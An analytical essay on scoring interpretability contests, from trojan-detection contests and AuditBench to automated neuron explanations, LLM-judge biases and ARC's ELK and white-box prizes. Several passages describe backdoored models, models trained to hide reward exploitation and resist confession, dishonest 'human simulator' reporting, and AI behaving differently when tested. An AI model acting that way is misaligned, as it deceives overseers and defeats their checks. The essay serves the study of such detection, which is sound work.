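The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Some of the wrong guesses suggest a problem with the answer key. The carrot made the network report a drum, and two entrants guessed a barrel and a basket as the trigger. The potted plant made it report a punching bag, and one entrant guessed boxing gloves. A network could easily have learned to associate boxing gloves with punching bags from ordinary photographs, so this guess may be true of the model. It still counted as wrong because the key contained only the planted triggers.

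Tagade and Rumbelow describe the same difficulty as entrants. When they searched for images that most strongly activated a class, the class's ordinary features tended to obscure subtler ones such as the planted trigger. They changed their method to reduce this effect, but it still appeared in their results. A method that accurately identifies what matters most to the network can therefore score lower than one that filters out ordinary features.

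Nicolson did better in the second contest than in the first, perhaps because the two tested different uses of his method. The first measured whether an explanation worked for outside workers, who saw a fixed list of five concepts and couldn't ask further questions. In the second, which measured whether a specialist could find a fault with his own tool, Nicolson could test any word that came to mind, see how sensitive the network was to it, and use the result to choose the next word. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) takes his four correct guesses as a sign that the method suits this kind of interactive debugging.

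The secret triggers were also easier to put into words, since all four were common objects with simple names, while eight of the twelve public ones were patches or styles. The organisers could have separated the two effects by also showing workers each entry's pictures or captions for the secret faults. Chance may also have affected the results, since only one guess separates four correct answers from three. A method that finds 75% of such triggers would find all four 32% of the time and exactly three 42% of the time.

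The main contest comes closer to measuring explainability than the second. A company that only wants its own engineers to find bugs would learn more from the second, provided it planted many more than four faults.

### Hidden objectives in language models

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tried a similar exercise with a language model. They trained it to exploit flaws in the system that rewards its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it.

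This is encouraging, but an organiser could not use such a result to rank teams or tools. Each team provides one success or failure, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test with a different tool. If each team had a 50% chance of success, at least three of the four teams would succeed 31% of the time.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a quiet political bias, in copies of one language model. They trained some copies on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. Another language model then decided whether any guess was right.

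With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internal signals. It generated many varied texts for the model to continue and passed the results to the agent. Tools that read or alter the model's internal signals helped less. On models trained on documents, with the weaker of the two protections against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger protection, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

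A score for finding faults does not necessarily measure explainability. In about a third of attempts, the agent could find the fault by talking to the model, without any explanation of its internals. An organiser who wants to credit an explanation method should therefore subtract the score investigators achieve without it.

The score also depends on both the quality of the evidence and the skill of the investigator. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems that it could not solve. An interpretability tool found internal features related to the format of such problems, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A contest that marks only the final answer would give the tool a low score, although a better investigator might have succeeded with the same evidence.

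### Detecting hidden triggers in the TrojAI programme

From 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a much larger programme on planted triggers. The agency feared that attackers could hide such triggers in models that government agencies obtain from outside. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how research teams built programs to detect the triggers. TrojAI tested these detectors on models hidden from the teams and had a public leaderboard.

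TrojAI originally asked only whether a model contained a planted trigger, so a team could be right without explaining anything. One group of methods looked for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. These methods were fast and worked best on small models, but an anomaly alone doesn't identify the trigger. The other group came closer to explaining the fault by reconstructing the trigger from the model's behaviour. This took much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

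The teams had to do a lot of extra work whenever the programme moved to a new field, because a technique that worked on image models often failed on language models. This limits how far the SaTML results apply to explaining other kinds of network. According to the report, the traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models, partly because there are far too many possible inputs to search.

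The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from ordinary training data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. They complicate scoring in a detection contest for the same reason as the boxing gloves. If the answer key lists only planted triggers, flagging an untouched model because of a natural trojan is scored as a false alarm, even though the detector has found a real weakness.

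### Planted and natural faults

The main objection to all these tests is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues conceded in 2023 that finding a planted fault might be much easier than debugging a real system, because planting tends to create a strong link between trigger and response. Sheshadri and colleagues have a similar worry about their language models. Narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a harmful behaviour that develops during normal training may be spread more widely.

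Two SaTML entrants, Nicolson and Yun's team, looked for the planted faults by comparing the faulty network with a clean one to see what the extra training had changed. A developer who suspects a natural fault usually has no copy of the model without it. The two entrants' methods may still find natural faults, but the contest results don't show how well they would work without the comparison.

The strength of the link can't fully explain how easy a fault is to identify, though. Style triggers worked far more often than natural objects, which worked in only 18% to 43% of images, yet the styles were harder to identify. How a fault gets into a model also seems to matter. In the AuditBench experiments, which used the same 14 behaviours throughout, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. If success rates can differ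 by 29 points between two ways of planting the same behaviours, the rate for natural faults could differ from both by as much, in either direction.

The organisers' main defence, given by Casper and colleagues in the 2024 report, is that planted faults offer "a basic sanity check", though they accept that real bugs may not resemble planted ones. This is a good defence if planted faults differ from real ones only in being easier to find. A method that misses a strong and simple fault is unlikely to find a faint one, so failure would count against it even though success would prove little.

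The defence of planted faults as a sanity check is weaker if natural faults are different in kind. In Lipton's pneumonia example, the problem was a general pattern in the data, and a tool that shows such patterns well might be useless for finding a hidden trigger. The 2023 benchmark paper concedes that failure on its test may not be strong evidence against a tool. A sanity check also works best as a pass mark. The defence doesn't justify treating small differences in score as differences in quality, as a contest does when it awards $4,000 to the top scorer.

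Organisers can also make planted faults more realistic. Casper and colleagues consider the natural objects the most realistic of their triggers, because networks learn similar associations from ordinary data. Nicolson and colleagues went further by removing from their chest X-ray training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. The network could then learn to treat the device as a sign of the illness, as a real network might if its hospital data had the same gap.

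Nicolson and colleagues tested the explanation method by listing the 50 sentences from medical reports to which each network was most sensitive when diagnosing a collapsed lung. In the biased network, 44 of the 50 mentioned devices, compared with 13 in a network trained on the full data, so the method clearly detected the planted bias. The 13 sentences are hard to interpret because there was no ground truth for the ordinary network. It may also rely on devices to some extent, or the method may have produced noise, and the researchers say it is difficult to tell which.

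Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models with faults planted in many different ways, because nobody knows which way best resembles a real fault. The TrojAI programme provides some more direct support for using planted faults, since Reese and colleagues report that some of its methods can also help to find and fix natural flaws.

### Labels from altered olympiad problems

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) lists among its competitions, has no planted faults. It uses leading entries from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI systems solve very hard mathematical problems. Entrants must determine whether a model solved a problem by sound reasoning or by a shortcut that fails if the problem changes slightly. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, argue that earlier benchmarks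 are so tightly controlled that they reveal little about how the most advanced models behave.

The organisers get their answer key by testing the models on altered problems. In one problem, for example, the model is given the three sides of a triangle and must find a certain length. Mathematicians write the solution as a short program, which can also calculate the right answer for other triangles. The organisers then give the model many altered versions. If it solved the original but fails most of the altered versions, they label it as not robust for that problem and that kind of change. A model that fails 12 of 20 versions would get this label, and one that fails 8 would count as robust, although the organisers plan to leave out borderline cases.

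An entry is a program that receives a problem, a model and a kind of change, and returns "robust" or "not robust". The score is the share of correct answers on a hidden test set, which should contain 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. If the cases were independent, the standard error for an entry that gets 70% right would be about 3 percentage points. It will probably be larger because each problem appears with several models.

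An earlier version of the rules, on the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, describes a different score, based on whether entries pick the robust model from each pair. This task is easier in one respect, because it only requires comparing two models, not deciding how much robustness is enough.

The organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026. Their proposal reports results only for two simple programs of their own, tested on a single model with 8 billion parameters. One uses signs of robustness in the model's internal signals as it processes the end of the problem, and was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. The other uses signs of the model's confidence while it reasons, and was right 69% of the time (±10 points).

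The models developed their weaknesses on their own, so the objection to planted faults does not apply. But this also means the organisers know only that a model gets the altered triangles wrong, not which step of its reasoning fails, so they can't check whether an entry has identified the right mechanism. They don't ask entrants to identify one either, since the answer is a single word. The rules let entrants use any information about the model, including statistics computed without examining its internals.

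An entry could do well without examining the reasoning. Suppose one model is robust on 80% of its problems and another on 30%. A program that always answers "robust" for the first and "not robust" for the second is right 75% of the time if both models appear equally often, which is better than either of the organisers' programs. Entrants could learn how often each model is robust from the public data, which will cover every type of model in the test. The organisers intend to report results for each model separately, which should expose this trick, but the ranking will still use the overall score.

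The organisers expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough to predict its robustness, and therefore that entrants will benefit from studying its internal workings. They admit this is an assumption. If an entry that uses only the model's answers wins, they would count that as a useful result, because it would provide a simpler way to check whether a model is reliable.

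## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

The SaTML organisers paid 100 people to look at each entry's explanations, which covered only twelve faults. The language model GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, too many for any researcher to hire people to check an explanation of each one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used the newer model GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to take the human readers' place. Researchers now call this approach automated interpretability.

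### Describe, predict, compare

A neuron produces a number, its activation, at each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 some passages with a neuron's activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only the description and a passage, and predicted the activation at each token. A program computed the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The prediction step is forward simulation, which is probably the task FICO's readers had, but here a model did it.

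Suppose a neuron responds mainly to hot drinks, and GPT-4 has described it as "words about food and drink". All the figures are invented.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 |
| drank | 2 | 6 |
| tea | 8 | 9 |
| with | 0 | 0 |
| lemon | 0 | 5 |

If $a_t$ is the real and $p_t$ the predicted activation at token $t$, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are their averages, the score is

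$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(p_t-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2}} = \frac{44}{\sqrt{48 \times 62}} \approx 0.81.$$

The description was too broad, and "lemon" lowered its score the most. If the prediction for that word had been 0, the score would have been 0.92. A real test pools the tokens of many passages.

According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. More than 1,000 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8, but the score only measures how well a description predicts which text activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested these descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

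### Cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now explain the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a list of features. The list can contain millions of features, but only a few are active at a time.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper tests of feature descriptions. In detection, the scoring model is given a description and picks out which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marks fit the description. The paper estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a Llama model would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Predicting every activation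 would cost $3,600 or $18,700, depending on whether the scorer handles all tokens at once.

Yes-or-no tests need a baseline. For each feature, *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses a detection test with ten random passages and four from text that activates the feature. If none of the random passages activates it, a scorer that always answers "no" is right on ten of the 14 passages, or 71%.

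### Shortcuts in the test passages

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) found less obvious ways to score well without a description. Neuronpedia, a public website about models' internal features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. For GPT-2, it cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active. In a random sample of 500 features, this peak fell on the middle token in 91.3% of activating passages. The marks on those passages therefore nearly always included the middle token, while the marks on the other passages almost never did. The invented sentence about tea has the same flaw. On the GPT-2 tests, a rule that always predicts activity on the middle token alone would score 0.97, higher than the model that read the description.

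To measure how well such patterns alone predict the answers, Chen wrote rules that could use token positions, the marks and the order of the passages, but not the description or the text, and compared these rules with language models on the same test items. The first three rows of the table give balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of correct answers on activating and on non-activating passages, so guessing scores 0.5. The last row gives correlations.

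| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | "Yes" if the middle token carries a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | "Yes" if the number of marks differs from the number on non-activating passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 | The same counting rule | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

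The last rule works because OpenAI's files list the five most activating passages first. Chen thought of it only after seeing the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order. The first rule's score is also uncertain, because Neuronpedia does not store the marks and Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the marks on non-activating passages were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. The counting rule does not depend on these positions.

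The language models may not have used the shortcuts. Each was tested on 16 items where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and they rarely followed the rule on those items. But the sample is small, and Chen could not determine whether the models used the number of marks.

Chen then cut 64-token windows at random from ordinary web text, so that the peak activation could fall anywhere in a window, and had two models predict activations for 49 features. The models were Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers instead of writing text, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

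| Predictor | Cropped passages | Natural windows |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle token | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Jev with the right description | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Llama with the right description | 0.39 | 0.19 |

On the natural windows, Jev's score fell to 0.01 and Llama's to 0.02 when they received descriptions of other features, so both models were using the correct descriptions when they had them. With the correct descriptions, both scored lower than on the cropped passages, but the natural windows were also longer and had a different mix of text, so the missing shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Features that scored well on one set mostly scored well on the other (a rank correlation of 0.73 for Jev). Chen's preplanned test did not show that the shortcut changed the ranking, but with 49 features it could have missed a partial change.

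Training a scorer on cropped passages is riskier. Chen trained a small network to predict from a description where a feature would be active. It scored 0.526 on new features, while an identical network trained without descriptions scored 0.438. The first network's score fell to 0.193 on natural windows.

### Blank and shuffled descriptions

An organiser who uses a model as the reader should therefore repeat the test without a useful description and count only the gain over that result. The organiser can leave the description blank or shuffle the descriptions so that each feature gets another feature's. Jev's gain over shuffled descriptions on the natural windows was 0.331 − 0.013 = 0.318. One of Paulo and colleagues' scores already includes such a control, because it measures how much better a model predicts a passage after reading the description than after reading a fixed placeholder.

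The choice of control can change the conclusion. Chen's network trained without descriptions reached 83% of the score of the network trained with them. Yet the network trained with descriptions kept only 12% of its score when given a blank description and 31% when given a shuffled one, which suggests that it relied mostly on the descriptions. It had never seen a blank during training, so the blank may have confused it. Chen therefore recommends that researchers also report the score of the best rule that ignores the description. A score counts as evidence about a description only if it beats that rule's score. Jev passes this test on the natural windows but fails it on the cropped passages.

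In a contest, comparing an entry with shuffled descriptions also catches a trick that comparing it with blank ones would miss. An entrant who knows about the cropping could use every description to tell the scorer to answer "yes" if the middle token carries a mark. Suppose this entry scores 0.95 with the right descriptions, 0.93 with shuffled ones and 0.55 with blanks. Its gain is 0.40 over the blanks but only 0.02 over the shuffled descriptions, because they all contain the same instruction.

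Organisers can also remove the cues. Chen proves that if the marks on both kinds of passage follow the same distribution, no rule based on marks alone will beat guessing on average. Chen has not yet built a test that meets this condition.

### Agreement between runs and with people

Even a real gain can depend on which passages the organiser draws. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the texts, the random draw, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. Together these choices affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did, although researchers use the scores to compare designs. When a model predicted activations for the smaller of their two test models, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the design for less than 7%.

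Detection was the most stable test overall, but its intraclass correlation across draws was only 0.18 on the smaller model. Averaging ten independent draws would raise this to about 0.68, according to the formula for averaging several judges. Average scores over many features changed little under most conditions, which is reassuring for a contest that ranks entries by their averages. But the ten highest-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with those in the next, so a prize for the best single explanation would be awarded almost at random.

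Several studies have compared model readers with people. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for predicted activations and 0.59 for detection. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), readers saw five passages without a description and had to find the one that did not activate the same feature as the other four. Across 56 features, the success rates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of people had a rank correlation of 0.85. On a smaller set, the correlation between two people was 0.87. However, the human readers were the researchers themselves.

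*C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini gave the same answers as three annotators 97.3% of the time in a test on 30 features, but that the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. Much of the agreement may be due to chance if few of the passages activate a feature.

The same gap appears when models judge the quality of answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges. On a benchmark of human preferences, the highest kappa was only 0.51, although that judge agreed with people 85% of the time. The 85% leaves out ties, which probably explains part of the difference. On a benchmark where one answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. An organiser therefore has to test the particular model against people on the contest's own task.

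### Biases of model judges

A contest could also have a model rate explanations, as a jury does. Like human jurors, models tend to favour plausible prose, and they also have biases of their own. Norman and colleagues found two model judges that gave almost the same verdicts every time but were strongly influenced by the order of the answers. One, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Organisers can cancel out this bias by showing the model each pair in both orders.

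The effect of answer length is harder to generalise about. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and the verdicts of any of their 21 judges. But in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which included lengthened answers, a Llama model and two other models favoured the longer versions, Claude favoured the shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. An entrant who knew which judge the contest used could adjust the length of every explanation to suit it.

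Model judges may also favour their own writing. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used rubrics that a program could check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written the answer. On a medical benchmark with more subjective rubrics, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

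Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer may do little to reduce a judge model's preference for its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing the names changed the effect by only about 8%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged sets of story requirements selected from a shared list, so that no judge could recognise its own style. The preference disappeared when names were hidden, but when they were shown, judges gave higher scores to whatever carried their own label, even if the label was false. Organisers should therefore hide the names, but a judge may still recognise its own style in explanations written as prose. Several finalists in Medicare's fraud contest used language models to write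 their explanations, and a judge model from the same family might have favoured them.

These biases are a smaller problem when the model has to predict something with the explanation instead of rating it.

### Cost, repeatability and scale

Despite these problems, model readers let organisers afford some experiments that would be too expensive to run with people. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) puts the cost of one round of scoring at $77.81 with models and an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 with human annotators. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, a detection test costs about 0.6 cents per feature, so organisers can also afford shuffled descriptions and ten random draws.

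A language model can be tested on the same passage with the right description, with a wrong one and with none, without carrying over any memory between tests as a human reader would.

How consistently a language model judges the same input depends on its settings. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts with randomness turned off, but as few as 70% at a higher randomness setting. Chen scored identical inputs twice with Jev and got exactly the same value for fewer than 10% of tokens, although the two sets of values correlated at 0.995 or higher. Differences this small should rarely change a ranking.

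### Entrants who can query the judge

An entrant with access to the scoring model can write hundreds of descriptions for each feature and submit the one that scores best. Some ways of raising the score also improve the descriptions. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising each description to fit the neuron's real activations. But entrants would also find wordings that raise the score without helping human readers understand the feature.

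Research on search systems shows that a language model's scores can drift from human judgement when the systems being scored use the same model. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), the judging model was used to reorder the results of 60 entries from a contest on finding relevant documents. Its scores rose well above those from people, and it no longer agreed with people about which of the top systems were better. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Insider Knowledge* that the correlation between the judge's rankings and people's was 0.89 for ordinary systems and 0.63 once systems used the judge as a component. People also rated such systems higher, so the gains were partly real.

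Dietz and colleagues built a report-writing system and found that it could get near-perfect scores if it knew parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's instructions or the answer key. They recommend keeping these secret and using more than one method of evaluation. An organiser of an explainability contest could let entrants practise on one model and compute the final scores with another, using passages nobody has seen. People would then need to read only a sample from the leading entries to check that the descriptions make sense to human readers.

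## Computed scores and judges' discretion in three research prizes

Secret test passages help to protect a score, but some research goals have no score to protect. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group concerned with keeping advanced AI systems under human control, offered prizes for ways to make a model report honestly what it knows. Nobody could measure success, so ARC's researchers judged each idea by trying to break it. In 2026 ARC opened a second contest, in which a formula decides most of the prize money and ARC's own judgement the rest. Martian, a company that works on interpretability, offered $1 million and published a list of problems instead of a formula. (ARC is unrelated to ARC Prize, which runs contests on the ARC-AGI puzzles.)

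### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its 2022 problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The contest rules, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, describe a model that has learned to predict what a video will show next. To predict well, the model may need information that people watching the video lack. For example, if someone disconnects a security camera and replaces its picture with a convincing fake, the model's internal signals may reflect this while a guard sees nothing unusual. The developers want to train the model to answer simple questions, such as whether the camera still works.

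Training could produce either of two ways of answering. A "direct translator" would put the model's own information into human terms and answer that the camera is disconnected. A "human simulator" would work out what a person would conclude from the picture and answer that all is well. Both give the same answer whenever people can find out the truth, so people grading the answers can't tell which one they have trained. The human simulator's answers are as plausible as possible but not faithful to what the model has learned, the combination that worried Jacovi and Goldberg in their courtroom example.

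### Prizes for forcing a new counterexample

Each entrant proposed a training method. The judges then played a "breaker", trying to describe a specific situation in which the method would still produce dishonest answers. ARC listed nine features such a situation might have. For instance, imitating a person might take far less computation than translating the model's information, or the tampering might stay hidden whatever anyone did afterward. An entry qualified for a prize if it handled every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker needed a new one.

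An entrant might propose penalising long computations, hoping that honest answers are the quickest to compute. ARC could reject this at once, because its list already included situations where imitation is quicker. If the entrant solved that problem, and the judges could defeat the new version only with a new kind of situation, the entry would win at least $5,000. An idea that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it seemed promising enough or if breaking it took a new insight. ARC also offered money for new counterexamples and for clarifying some part of the problem.

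A prize therefore meant that the judges had learned of an obstacle, or a way past one, that they had not written down before, but not that the method worked. Experts can recognise this kind of progress even when nobody knows how far away the solution is. Because ARC paid everyone who met its standard, it didn't have to rank proposals that had nothing in common.

The standard for winning also changed during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, which every later entry then had to handle too. The same proposal could therefore win in January and fail in February. A test of explanations should not work this way, but the rule makes sense for an organiser who is paying for new ideas.

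In its summary of the results, the Alignment Research Center reported 197 proposals. It awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. About one proposal in six won a prize above an honourable mention, and these prizes averaged $7,800. Nobody won the $50,000 prize.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone who sees a judge's counterexample can ask whether the situation is possible and whether the training method would really fail in it, whereas a jury's mark of 3.8 for soundness gives a reader nothing specific to dispute. Failure to find a counterexample is less informative, because the proposal may be sound or the judges may not have thought hard enough.

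The size of a prize is also harder to check than the verdict. *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists the winners and amounts and reports that the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. ARC promised to release summaries of the proposals with their counterexamples after the final deadline. In the meantime, a commenter on the post asked whether the proposals were public anywhere. Even with the counterexamples, a reader would have trouble working out why one proposal earned $20,000 and another $5,000.

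ARC also said in its announcement that it would have paid Holden Karnofsky $15,000 for his proposals, but that he was ineligible because he sat on its board. Publishing the amount let readers see both that the conflict-of-interest rule had cost an insider money and that the judges had thought well of his work.

Prizes for single proposals can overlook people who contributed to them. When ARC opened the contest, it gave retroactive prizes to four existing proposals, including one by David Dalrymple. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple estimated that he would have been only half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, so he asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of his prize. The fraction comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which people could have joined. Viteri's comment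 adds nothing if it comes first and half of the value if it comes second, which averages to one quarter.

### A formula for random networks

ARC's 2026 contest has a measurable goal. It runs on AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, and AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains the task. Entrants receive a network's weights and must estimate the average output of each neuron in its last layer over random inputs. The obvious method is sampling, or running the network on many inputs and averaging the results. ARC hopes for "white-box" methods that get the answer from the weights instead. It eventually wants to know whether an AI system would ever undermine human control, and sampling might never find the rare situation where it would. A very capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently.

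The networks have random weights and have learned nothing. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights and replaces negative results with zero:

$$h^{(\ell)} = \max\left(0,\; W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)}\right),$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is a list of independent, normally distributed inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

For the first layer, the weights give the exact answer. If a neuron has two inputs with weights of 3 and 4, the weighted sum is normal with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, and its average, with negative values counted as zero, is $5/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 1.99$. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.29. In later layers the inputs are no longer normal or independent, so such calculations become approximate and their errors build up with depth.

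The score for each network is

$$s = \text{MSE} \times \max\left(q,\; \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

where MSE is the average squared error over the last layer's neurons, $C$ is the computation that the entry used, $B$ is the budget and $q$ limits the discount for cheap methods. An entry's overall score is its average over the test networks, and the lowest wins. If one entry has an error of 2.0 and uses 60% of the budget, it scores 1.2 and beats a more accurate entry that has an error of 1.5 but uses the whole budget. AIcrowd first set $q$ at 0.5. The participant jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, lists an entry that scored only 0.46 times its average error, so the organisers seem to have lowered the limit later.

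The organisers get the reference values by sampling far more than the budget allows, and they can make as many new networks as they like. The prizes therefore depend on a private re-run with networks that nobody has seen, and if two entries are close, the organisers can add more networks until the difference is clear. Getting the same precision from human readers could take hundreds of hours.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists the main prizes for both phases, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) gives the later changes and dates.

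| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 32 layers of 256 neurons | 16 layers of 1,024 neurons |
| Best scores | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Best algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Status in early October 2026 | Private re-run in progress | Open until 17 October |

The formula allocates 80% of this money in both phases. Neither phase had official results by early October. An entrant commenting under AIcrowd's Phase 2 announcement says winners will be named on 15 November.

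### What the leaderboard leaves out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards the contribution prizes at its own discretion. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), they go to the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. ARC favours "mechanistic" ideas, which work from the structure of the network, over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code. Entrants must send a technical write-up tied to exactly one graded submission, so the method they describe must be the one that produced the score.

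The leaderboard for the Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge doesn't show whether a method is mechanistic. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* states that the organisers strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic, but AIcrowd later reported that the methods that did best in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The rules also encourage entrants to use language models and don't require them to understand the resulting code, so the $50,000 first prize could go to a program its author can't explain.

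A result from Phase 1 shows that a score can improve a lot without anyone understanding why. One simple method treats the signals in every layer as normally distributed, and its estimates come out slightly too high. A participant found that multiplying them by about 0.992 cut the squared error to roughly a third. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the forum post that jamesrahenry later updated, lists the derivation of that number as an open problem, but the leaderboard gives the same credit whether or not anyone can explain it.

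Mechanistic work can also be too inaccurate to score well on the leaderboard. Team Puffi submitted one entry based on sampling and a mechanistic one that uses a new way of tracking how signals vary together. In the team's own tests, the mechanistic entry had 77% less error in the last layer than an established method of the kind ARC's researchers had published. It still scored about 18 times worse than the team's sampling entry. Another participant proved, for an idealised version of the network, that no rule in a large class of sampling rules could do more than a tiny fraction of a percent better than one already in use. Such a result can save other researchers months of work, but it doesn't lower anyone's error. These accounts come from the participants, and jamesrahenry, who also competed, compiled them with the help of a language model.

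A competition judged on scores alone would also have left most of this unpublished. One write-up in the census counted 864 submissions, out of 1,405 graded, that scored better than its own, and nearly all of them were undocumented. According to the census, "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". ARC requires prize winners to release their code, but this covers only a few teams, and code doesn't record what a team tried and abandoned.

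### The limits of ARC's discretion

ARC may still overlook the work that its discretionary prize was meant to find. It plans to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries, and AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) puts the number at roughly ten, possibly more. An entry like Team Puffi's second one may not be among them. ARC's criterion, the largest improvement over "previously-known methods", is also ambiguous here, because Team Puffi's entry is a large advance over earlier mechanistic methods but no advance over sampling.

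Without the score requirement, a judge could reward an elegant theory that predicts nothing. The unrelated ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* (2026) requires each paper to come with working code that demonstrates its approach, but the code need not score well. Judges mark the papers against a rubric, and the host may award money to those marked above 4.5. This leaves more room for promising approaches that score poorly, but it requires more reading.

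ARC also has an opinion on a question its entrants are disputing. At the town hall it said that methods based on cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution, would probably beat carefully spaced sampling in the long run. The census describes that family as "closed as a competitor" for the Phase 1 networks. Both could be right, since ARC was talking about future methods. But an entrant whose work suggests that ARC's approach won't work has to convince the people who chose it. Adding one or two outside judges might help with this, but excluding board members from the prizes doesn't.

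### Judgement behind the formula

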